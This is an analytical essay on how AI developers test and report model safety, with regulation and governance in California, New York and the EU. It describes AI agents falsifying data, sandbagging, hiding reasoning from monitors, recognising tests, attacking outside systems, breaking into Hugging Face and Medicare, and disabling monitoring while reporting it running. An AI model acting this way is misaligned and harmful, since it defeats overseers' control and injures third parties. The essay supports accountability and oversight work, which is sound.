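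OpenAI doesn't give the number of runs for the honeypot test, but it reports that Astra solved the assigned problem legitimately 1.3 per cent of the time, which requires at least 75 runs. If there were only 75, Astra could attack the honeypot in 3.9 per cent of such situations and still have about a 5 per cent chance of making no attacks in the test. With 1,000 runs, the same chance would correspond to an attack rate of 0.3 per cent. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the card to stress that an absence of failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

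The number of test runs behind a safety claim matters because a small test can miss rare behaviour. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Astra for deception, found that it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. Sol had done so in 36 of 100 runs. If Apollo had run the task only 100 times with Astra, it would have had an 84 per cent chance of seeing no falsification.

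The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra sometimes attacked software projects outside the exercise, for example by inventing identities to win developers' trust and slip malicious code past them. The results below, all from OpenAI's card, cover different kinds of misconduct, some much more serious than others, so they can't be averaged into a single failure rate for Astra.

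| Tester and behaviour | Failures | Runs | Failures per million at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI: malicious acts outside the exercise, rules silent on internet access | 60 | 499 | 120,000 |
| AISI: the same, rules forbidding internet access more explicitly | 2 | 500 | 4,000 |
| Apollo: falsified data | 17 | 10,000 | 1,700 |
| OpenAI: serious misconduct in replayed coding tasks | 34 | 54,218 | 630 |
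| Apollo: falsified data, after an explanation of the harm it would do | 0 | 20,000 | 0 (limit about 150) |

A reader who saw only the honeypot result would not have guessed any of this. One change to the instructions cut the failure rate AISI measured by a factor of 30, so a failure rate describes a model only in a particular situation. Applying it to "a million uses" assumes that those uses resemble the test. Sometimes this assumption makes the model look worse than it is in ordinary use, because testers deliberately choose situations that provoke bad behaviour, and ordinary customers rarely create them.

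The arithmetic also assumes that the trials are independent. If the 100 trials are ten attempts at each of ten tasks, and the model always does the same thing on the same task, there are only ten pieces of evidence, and the limit rises from 3 per cent to 26 per cent. The honeypot test has two planted services. If Astra's conduct depends mostly on the kind of service it finds, even thousands of runs would still be weak evidence of what it would do with a third kind. Failures in real use may not be independent either. Every copy of a model has the same flaws, so customers could see no failures for months and then thousands on the day that a widely used piece of software changes.

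### Models that recognise a test

If an AI model can tell when it is being tested, its behaviour in the test could be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere, just as drivers slow down when they see a speed camera. Apollo found that, at one high reasoning setting, Astra mentioned the possibility of a test in 41 per cent of samples, compared with 28 per cent for an older model, GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra did so in 51 per cent. Apollo had three days for the work and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour under these conditions were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

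Suppose a model recognises half of its tests and behaves perfectly whenever it does. Then only 50 of 100 clean trials are evidence of how it behaves in real use, and the upper limit on its failure rate doubles from about 3 per cent to about 6 per cent. More trials can make up for a small sample, but if the model recognises every test, no number of clean trials sets any limit.

A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour, so OpenAI checked whether recognition had made a difference. In the replayed coding tasks, it excluded every case where either model had mentioned a test in its chain of thought. Astra had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol in the remaining cases, compared with 53 per cent fewer across all cases. If Astra had behaved well only because it thought it was being tested, one would expect its advantage to shrink. OpenAI also found that much of Astra's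 reasoning about the honeypot exercise was about whether the task was deliberately impossible, not about the trap.

These checks only work if a model writes down that it has recognised a test. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that this earlier Claude model could often distinguish tests from real use without saying so. Astra also has more control over its written reasoning than Sol. When OpenAI gave the models instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, Astra complied in 61 per cent of medium-length chains of thought and Sol in 16 per cent.

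A model that recognizes a test can also look worse than it is. AISI noticed that Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies in the simulation. If Astra attacks outsiders only when it has correctly worked out that they don't exist, AISI's results are much less alarming. But in earlier incidents, models from other companies had said that parts of their environment were simulated and then acted against real targets. AISI was still investigating when OpenAI published.

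A capability claim such as "not CB-2" could be wrong if the model did badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 85 to 69 per cent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its chain of thought caught fewer than 11 per cent of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that sandbagged in secret. Astra was following instructions, so this is evidence that it can sandbag, not that it intends to. But a company that uses low scores to show that its model is safe now has to explain why it believes the model was trying to do well.

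### A standard for reporting tests

Medicine has had a reporting standard for clinical trials, called CONSORT, for decades. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose something similar for AI tests. STREAM covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, in chemistry and biology. Its writers consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and settled on 28 criteria in six groups:

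- *Threat relevance*: which attacker and ability the test concerns, which scores would count for or against danger, and an example question with its answer.
- *Construction and grading*: the number and type of questions, who wrote and checked the answers, and how the graders worked.
- *Elicitation*: the exact version of the model, the safeguards in force and the methods used to bring out its ability.
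- *Performance*: typical and best scores, the number of runs and the uncertainty.
- *Baseline*: who the human experts were and how they did, or another comparison if experts were not practical.
- *Interpretation*: the overall conclusion, what would have changed it, forecasts of near-term performance, how long staff had to study the results before release, and any notable disagreements.

Under STREAM, a report earns one point for satisfying a criterion, half a point for meeting a stated minimum and nothing otherwise. Only information in the report itself counts, so a company gets no credit for a human baseline that appears only in a separate academic paper. McCaslin and colleagues caution that STREAM grades the reporting, not the test or the model. A company could therefore earn full marks for thoroughly describing a useless test.

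One of their model answers shows what they want from an interpretation. In it, an imaginary company registers with an outside body, in advance, how it will interpret its model's test score. A score below 60 per cent, the level of a science undergraduate, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert laboratory skills. A higher score would be only weak evidence that the model has them, and would lead to more testing. Readers learn what each outcome would mean before the result comes in, and that the test is much better at ruling danger out than at confirming it.

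*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the criteria to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, chosen because they were among the most detailed available. No test in the Gemini report at least partly met more than 5 of its 19 applicable criteria, and none in the Opus 4 report more than 11 of 23. For o3, the count was 11 of 20 on one test and 8 of 22 on another. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were at least partly met by one or more of the reports, so the companies could have improved their reports a lot just by adopting one another's reporting practices.

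Some of the omissions changed the meaning of a result. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 per cent on a virology test that asked them to choose one correct answer. The equal scores suggest no progress, but on the harder version that the test's makers recommend, where a model must find all the correct answers, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35.

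None of the three companies printed an example question, fully described its elicitation or specified what evidence would have changed its conclusion. All three graders had helped to write STREAM, and they admit that reasonable people could score some items differently, but they sent their assessments to the companies for comment. Their sample is now old. By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting the number of questions and a numerical threshold for each of its four tests of practical laboratory knowledge, and the size of the expert group for three of them. It had also adopted the harder virology format, but still described its elicitation only thinly.

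STREAM doesn't cover studies in which people attempt a task with a model's help, such as the one behind Anthropic's November figures, or tests of a model's conduct, such as the honeypot. McCaslin and colleagues think many of the criteria would also apply to these, and they describe other proposals that fill some of the gaps. "Audit Cards" would record who carried out a test and what access and resources they had. Scorecards for whole companies, such as the Foundation Model Transparency Index, cover much broader questions.

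### What companies have good reason to withhold

Developers can justify withholding some of this information. Accounts of how testers got round safeguards are risky to publish, and so is a full exam on making pathogens, which would help someone who wants to make one. Publishing the questions may also ruin the test, because they can end up in the next model's training data. Good elicitation methods are worth money to competitors. OpenAI describes the safeguards section of the Astra card as a public summary of an internal report, which contains details that might help attackers. While the makers of products that Astra had broken into were still fixing the flaws, OpenAI also withheld the products' names, as any responsible security researcher would.

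STREAM accepts most of this. It omits or revises criteria that biosecurity experts and people familiar with company testing thought too sensitive. But a company can black out the pathogen and the method in an example question and still let readers see how difficult it is. Publishing one question also does little to spoil a test of several hundred. Where even that would reveal too much, STREAM gives credit if the company shows the details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishes that body's statement about them.

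Security is a good reason to withhold elicitation methods, attack details and the text of questions. It is a much weaker reason to leave out the number of trials, the margin of error, the qualifications of the human experts or the number of days staff had to interpret the results, because nobody can build a weapon from those. A company might worry that a striking score would attract people who want to misuse its model, but it has usually published the score already.

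Secrecy is an especially poor excuse for not giving the conditions that would have changed the conclusion. Reed and colleagues suggest a better excuse, which is that companies weigh many kinds of evidence together and the science is too young for rigid cut-offs. Reed and colleagues therefore ask only for an indicative set of results that would have signalled more danger, which the company could revise later. Anthropic could say, without helping attackers, roughly how many days of saved work, on what kind of project, would have made it doubt that Opus 5.5 was below CB-2.

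## What managers and directors need to know

A company has no security reason to hide its methods or test results from its own chief executive and board. They can ask for the transcripts, the names of the pathogens and the first draft of the system card. Even so, OpenAI's leaders learned late about two serious incidents in 2026. In one, staff had seen early signs weeks before, but the people with the power to stop the work either never heard about those signs or did not understand them.

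### From the test to the boardroom

At OpenAI, a finding about a dangerous ability goes from the staff who run the tests to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of safety leaders from several departments. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, this group recommends which safeguards a model needs, and the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI announced in May 2024, oversees those decisions. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework to cover its new legal duties but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

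Suppose the Safety Advisory Group recommends delaying a model by two months and the chief executive rejects the advice. He may be right, since safety staff don't have to weigh everything else that a delay would affect. But if the directors see only his decision and his reasons, they won't know that anybody disagreed. To oversee the decision, they need the group's recommendation in its original wording.

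Under Anthropic's policy as it stood in 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer together made the decision on capability thresholds, and staff could report breaches of the policy to that officer anonymously. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It found that only Anthropic described anything like an executive risk officer in detail, and the median score on that criterion was zero. Most companies also used phrases like "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development, and did not make clear who had the final say or a veto.

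### Why the public card is no use to a director

A system card usually comes out with the model, after managers have decided to release it. OpenAI disclosed in its card for GPT-6 Astra that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor. A director would have wanted to know this during training, when the company could still have changed the training or spent more on other kinds of monitoring.

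The card's section on safeguards is only a summary. A director who has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough needs the internal report behind it, and probably help from someone who can explain it. It matters who writes the explanation, because staff responsible for the launch date will tend to describe a borderline result as a pass.

A card gives the company's conclusion but usually leaves out any arguments that came before it, which may be the most useful part for the board. A good board paper on Astra might have reported the drop in serious flags on replayed coding tasks and warned that Astra's less revealing reasoning could explain some of it. It might also have reported that two of the five people who ran the test (an invented detail) would have waited for a check that didn't depend on that reasoning, so that directors could ask them why.

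The paper should also link the result to a decision, for instance by stating how many days of saved work would have changed Anthropic's view of Opus 5.5. Companies can reasonably fear that outsiders would hold them to a number they later want to revise, but this is much less of a concern in a board's private discussions. Directors can agree on a provisional number before the test, write down what will happen if the result exceeds it, and revise the number next quarter if the testers learn something.

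### Seven weeks of warnings at OpenAI

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking a hacking test in an environment that OpenAI believed was sealed off from the internet. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI is fairly frank about what staff had seen beforehand. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent taking part in a message board that agents had improvised on an internal software server. The team also saw agents reach the internet without permission.

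On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, responders traced the activity to the hacking test and recognised that agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

A week later, heavy agent activity brought the server down. On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of the server, so they took it offline and blocked the routes they knew about. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for the response, although responders had identified the board eight days earlier.

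OpenAI's agents were back on the internet by 8 July and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. It connected the attack to its agents only on 20 July, after an alert about suspicious activity on its own network. It told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

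Part of the trouble was that OpenAI did not run its monitoring software on these tests. The software checked models' written reasoning for misconduct, and OpenAI was already running it on many training runs and most internal use of coding agents. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably a little generous, because OpenAI has used the incident to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour.

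More alerts might not have been enough. Staff received one on 27 June, worked out much of what was happening and let the run continue. That decision would have seemed more reasonable at the time than it does now, since OpenAI had asked these models to hack and anyone would expect to see signs of hacking. But somebody needed to be responsible for deciding when the agents had gone beyond the test. OpenAI now promises clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it.

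A new rule shifts the burden of proof for the most severe alerts. Responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The alert of 27 June was genuine, so the rule would have stopped the run if staff had rated it that severe. That would have required them to understand why a message board mattered, so the rule still depends on someone with the right expertise seeing the alert.

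Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised the affair as OpenAI missing several warning signs and failing to act on them. OpenAI wrote in its blog post that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in its technical report it wrote that they "could have". A director deciding whether anyone had failed to do their job would want to know which word the company meant.

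The technical report ends with a table of key events, many timed to the minute, from the agents' first file on the server in April to the clean-up in July. The table covers technical events, so it understandably omits when the Safety Advisory Group or the board first heard about any of them, but a director would need those dates to judge whether the reporting lines worked. Outsiders checked parts of OpenAI's account. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, and METR and Redwood Research separately investigated the agents' behaviour.

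### The Medicare files

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent working on a question about medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent saw anyone's medical records. Nobody at OpenAI noticed at the time. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces the company's explanation that it found the activity in mid-August while reviewing old training and test runs because of the Hugging Face attack.

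*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) arranges documents tabled in the Australian parliament into a timeline. The documents show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 55 days after the breach. The review covered "billions" of runs, which makes the delay easier to understand but also shows how much activity nobody had been checking as it happened. An alarm for unexpected internet access would probably have missed this agent, because looking up public statistics requires internet access. OpenAI needed to monitor what the agent did when a website refused it.

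OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia, a delay that had nothing to do with detection. On 10 September, it emailed an address where the public can report security flaws to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff there saw the message almost 36 hours later, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email. The Australian government was slow too, although an email to a general inbox about a "security vulnerability" gave little indication that an American company's AI had broken into a government system.

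Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, flew to Sydney in October to apologise. He told a parliamentary inquiry that OpenAI had treated the breach as a technical matter and should have contacted officials directly, according to a Guardian report relayed in Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI, Avustralya'da kırılan güveni yeniden kazanmak için çalışacak*. If so, a security team probably handled the breach as it would any software flaw, by reporting it through the owner's usual channel. That is sensible for an ordinary flaw, but a senior manager would have been more likely to see that a foreign government would regard the breach as an intrusion.

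Kwon also said OpenAI had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*). OpenAI has promised to notify affected parties immediately in future and is checking its agents' test activity back to November 2025 for other breaches.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| Agents break in | 11–13 July | 18 June |
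| Earlier signs that staff noticed | Late May, 27 June, 5 July | None disclosed |
| OpenAI connects the breach to its agents | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI tells the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| The public hears of OpenAI's involvement | 21 July, from OpenAI | Late September, from the Australian prime minister |
| Main thing missing | A rule for stopping the run, and monitoring of tests | Monitoring at the time, then a report to senior managers |

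The second delay in the Medicare case is more troubling for a board than the first. By 12 August, OpenAI had just been through the Hugging Face affair, so its leaders had good reason to ask to be told immediately about any similar breach. Two weeks later, it published its lessons from that affair, which included better escalation.

### Models that only staff can use

A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage at Hugging Face. IT Brief New Zealand describes another internal model that was told to report some results only in the company's messaging system. It spent about an hour finding a way past the restrictions, where earlier models had given up, and posted the results to a public website instead. Customers never use such models and there may be no system card for them, so a company's managers may be the only people able to judge whether they are safe.

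Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose a set of facts to record and disclose about models that staff use for sensitive work, such as AI research, writing training data or maintaining the company's computing systems. A faulty or compromised model in one of these jobs could distort safety research or poison the training of its successor. Their questions come under four headings:

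- *Capabilities*: how the internal model differs from the public ones, how it scores on tests of AI research, and what share of internal computing goes to such models.
- *Usage*: which tasks it does, how long it works without a person steering it, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
- *Safety mitigations*: what monitoring is in place, and whether anyone has tried to get the model to fool the monitors.
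- *Governance*: which uses the company forbids, who has access, which kinds of behaviour staff watch for and what they will do if they see them.

Charnock and colleagues put these questions to companies on behalf of outsiders, but a board could use the same list. A chief executive who asked in June how OpenAI monitored its internal models, and insisted on a complete answer, would have learned that the monitoring did not cover the hacking tests. If the chief executive had also asked what staff would do about worrying behaviour, they might have found that nobody was sure who could stop a run.

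However, the proposal covers only models that do sensitive work for the company. The models in both incidents were in training or under test, so on a strict reading, neither would count as internally deployed. A company that adopted the proposal should therefore extend it to any model that can use tools, including models still in training.

Besides the usual drawbacks of disclosure, publishing all of this could make rivals speed up when they see the figures on computing power, and a misaligned model might use a description of the safeguards to get round them. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving the public a summary and sending the details to regulators and trusted third parties. They admit that companies would still have some reason for reluctance, since the details may alarm a regulator. They reply that a company is better off finding a dangerous practice before it causes an accident.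 This is true of the company as a whole, but perhaps not of the manager who approved the practice.

California and the European Union already require some reporting on internal use, but according to Charnock and colleagues, neither specifies what the reports must contain. In September, after Reuters reported another episode involving OpenAI's agents, the company conceded that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misconduct in training and testing (Citizen Digital, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was writing its own framework. Without a framework, staff have to decide case by case whether to report an incident, even to their own managers.

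### Auditors and directors who answer to the company

An internal audit team checks whether a company follows its own rules. In a bank, it might pick fifty loans at random and see whether anyone verified the borrowers' incomes. At an AI developer, it could pick fifty security alerts and find out who saw each one, what they decided and whether the right manager heard about it. It could also compare a list of all running tests with a list of those being monitored. Neither check takes much knowledge of AI, and the second would have exposed OpenAI's monitoring gap. Internal auditors are less useful for deciding whether a capability threshold is in the right place.

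Seven of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined scored zero on internal audit. Companies had the most to gain from copying one another in governance, where a company that took the best practice from each framework would score 75 per cent, compared with a median of 20 per cent. These scores date from 2025 and measure what companies wrote down, so a company may have had auditors it didn't mention, or promised a check it never carried out.

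The usual objection to internal audit is that the auditors work for the people they check, so it matters whom they report to. Suppose a worrying finding has to pass through a team leader, a department head and the chief executive to reach the board, and each passes on 80 per cent of what they receive. The board then receives 0.8³, or 51 per cent, of the findings. If auditors pick up half of the findings that get lost and report them directly to the board, its share rises to 76 per cent. If they have to report through the chief executive, who still holds back a fifth of what reaches him, it rises only to 66 per cent, and the board will never see anything he is determined to keep from it.

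Companies in other industries deal with this by letting a board committee appoint and dismiss the head of audit. The committee can have the same weakness, though. OpenAI describes its Safety and Security Committee as independent, but part-time directors have to rely on executives for most of what they know, including what to ask about. They can partly correct for this by meeting testers without managers present and reading a sample of incident files themselves.

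Staff also have to feel safe telling managers and directors the truth. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers exposes the dangers of leaving safety to the companies. Whether or not those dismissals were justified, other employees will have drawn conclusions about the risks of speaking up. A formal right to dissent does little good if employees think they will lose their jobs for using it.

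The objection is weaker when the reader is a director rather than a member of the public, because directors can dismiss a chief executive who misleads them and can demand the raw records. Directors' interests are also closer than a regulator's to those of the staff who report to them, and in Crawford and Sobel's model, closer interests allow more precise communication. But if a board wants the same early release as its executives, accurate reporting won't make it more cautious. Outsiders rarely see internal audits. Nolan (2026) points out in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that, for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

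## What regulators receive and can check

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require frontier AI developers to publish some safety documents and send others to an authority in confidence. California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The EU's AI Act has applied to new frontier models since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to fine their developers since August 2026.

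Officials may learn something from a confidential filing that the public doesn't know, but the filing is still a company's account of itself. The laws differ most in what officials can do if they doubt that account.

### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The bill addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human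 oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. This definition excludes the harm done by a chatbot that gives thousands of people bad medical advice.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. Anthropic called its rewording of CB-2 a clarification. Companies have an incentive to describe changes that way, because the 30-day rule applies only to material changes.

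With each new model, the developer must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report, so the law mostly makes an existing practice compulsory. The law doesn't specify how detailed the summaries must be, so a company could probably comply without giving the number of trials or the human baseline, two of the things readers most need to interpret a test.

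Companies send two kinds of document to the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), an agency better known for its work on wildfires and earthquakes. The first summarizes any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models, and is due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses. The second reports any "critical safety incident" and is due within 15 days of discovery. It needs to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the company must also alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

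The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. A late change to the bill limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Theft of a model or loss of control over it now counts only if somebody dies or is injured. Nobody has reported injuries from the attack on Hugging Face, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. The attack could still qualify under the remaining category, which covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lawyers could dispute whether agents that improvised a message board met that description.

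### Redactions and false statements

A company may black out parts of the documents it publishes if necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years.

This rule partly solves the problem of silence, because a company that marks a redaction admits that the information exists. However, the transparency report contains only summaries. A company can leave an awkward result out of a summary without redacting anything, so readers would see no mark and have no reason to suspect a gap.

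An omission of that kind could still break the law if it made the summary misleading. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it, whether in a filing or a press interview. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. The law exempts statements only if they were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so a sincere belief with no evidence behind it gives no protection.

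A large developer that fails to file a document or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to the Assembly's analysis. Penalizing companies for breaking their own frameworks gives them a reason to promise less, or to keep phrases like "may consider", which are hard to violate.

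### What New York adds

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The act's text, *S. 8828* (New York State Senate), copies SB 53's definitions, redaction rule and ban on misleading statements almost word for word. But it gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The 72 hours start when a company knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has happened, so it can't gain time by delaying its conclusion.

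New York also has more control over the quarterly summaries, because a company needs the state's agreement to use a different schedule. A first violation can cost up to $1 million and each later one up to $3 million.

Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) lists what the statement must include, such as the owners of 5 per cent or more of the company, if it is private, and three people who will answer official inquiries. A company that fails to file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day. The state will publish a list of the companies that have filed, so outsiders will at least be able to see which have not.

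### What the EU adds

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

The Act sets out these duties in a few lines. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) fills in the details, and companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed. Meta refused, so it has to show compliance another way. Under the Code, a developer gives the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time it puts a model on the European market, or in some cases up to 15 business days later if it sends an interim report.

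A Model Report should contain much of the information that readers find missing from system cards. The company has to explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, what safety margin is left, and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate its argument. thezvi wanted similar information about Mythos 5.2, and Reed and colleagues looked for similar information in three system cards without finding it.

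The company must also hand over at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks. Random selection stops the company from picking its most flattering transcripts, but five samples can still miss a problem. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra looked for a way round a restriction in 19 per cent of runs, and five random samples would miss that behaviour about 35 per cent of the time (0.81^5).

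The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. For the public, a company has to publish only a summary, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. It can remove details that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
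| Who receives filings | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| Confidential risk documents | Summaries on internal use | Summaries on internal use | A Model Report for each model on the market |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

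### One finding, three authorities

In October 2026, OpenAI publicly disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Suppose that on February 10, 2027, another large developer discovers that a model only its staff use switched off the monitor in 4 of 500 long tasks and then reported that the monitor was running. The developer would rather not publish this.

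If the company decides that this demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk, it has to tell New York by February 13 and California by February 25. Officials in both states get a short statement but don't automatically get the transcripts, and neither law requires the company to mention that there were 500 tasks.

The company might instead decide that the episode was a software fault with no bearing on catastrophe, and so file no incident report. If it has assessed the risk from its internal use, the episode may appear in the next quarterly summary, perhaps in a sentence saying that staff found and fixed a weakness in monitoring. Most officials would not think to ask about that sentence.

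The AI Office might receive nothing, even though it has the right to the most detailed reports. The AI Act mainly covers models on the European market, and the company has kept this one in-house. If the company released the model in June, it would have to give the AI Office a full Model Report, and the public would get a system card that might not mention the monitor.

If the company never releases the model, the public could first hear of the episode in January 2028, when California and New York are due to publish annual reports on the critical safety incidents they have reviewed. Those reports contain anonymized, combined figures, so readers would not learn which company was involved. If the company had classed the episode as a software fault, California's report would not cover it, but New York's could, because the office there may add anything it considers relevant to safety.

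Some confidentiality is reasonable, and companies may write more frankly if competitors can't read what they submit. But confidentiality also prevents outsiders from judging whether the system works. The public can't see what Cal OES received in SB 53's first year, because the law exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from public records requests. The first annual report is due from January 1, 2027.

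### What an authority can do with a filing

OpenAI's honeypot test illustrates how what an official can check depends on her powers. If she could only read a summary, she would learn only that Astra never attacked the planted systems. If she could demand the records, she would also find out how many runs OpenAI had made. If she could test the model herself, she could plant a third kind of system and see whether Astra attacked it.

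Cal OES can do the first of these. SB 53 requires it to review incident reports, but doesn't require it to review the summaries on internal use or expressly empower it to demand the assessments behind them. The agency may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. The clause that allows this doesn't mention the summaries, so the legislators who would have to write a stricter law may never see them. New York's office can share both the incident reports and the summaries.

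The final bill also removed the California attorney general's power to write detailed rules, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The state's Department of Technology will instead advise the legislature each year on the law's definitions. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual third-party audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. The law firm ZwillGen lists those audits among the provisions that SB 53 left out.

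California could even stop receiving the incident reports. Cal OES may accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of its own, and that rule need not require developers to send anything to California. New York allows the same substitution but requires a copy of the report.

New York is better placed in some respects. Its office can write rules, and it can charge large developers for its running costs, so it shouldn't have to compete with other public services for money to hire specialists. It is part of the department that supervises the state's banks and insurers, which has long experience with companies that are reluctant to answer questions. But the Act's reporting provisions don't give the office the power to test a model.

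The EU has by far the most extensive powers. The Commission can demand documents and information from a developer. If these aren't enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the model through an interface or to its source code. It can then ask the developer to add safeguards, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer for refusing access, supplying misleading information or breaking the underlying rules.

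The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since August 2, 2026. It can request documents from a company without announcing it, so outsiders can't tell from a lack of news how often it has. There isn't yet enough evidence beyond the wording of the law to settle whether the Act's critics or defenders are right.

### California's case against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* calls it the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents. No court has yet ruled on the claims, so the details below are the state's allegations.

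The California Department of Justice says in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public" by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Attorney General Bonta contrasts OpenAI's assurances that it tested models under strict controls and constant oversight with the warning signs that it allegedly ignored or missed before the July attack. He also says that OpenAI's models cheat on tasks and try to deceive their monitors. Much of this comes from OpenAI's own publications, so the dispute will probably be more about what OpenAI knew when it gave its assurances than about whether these things happened.

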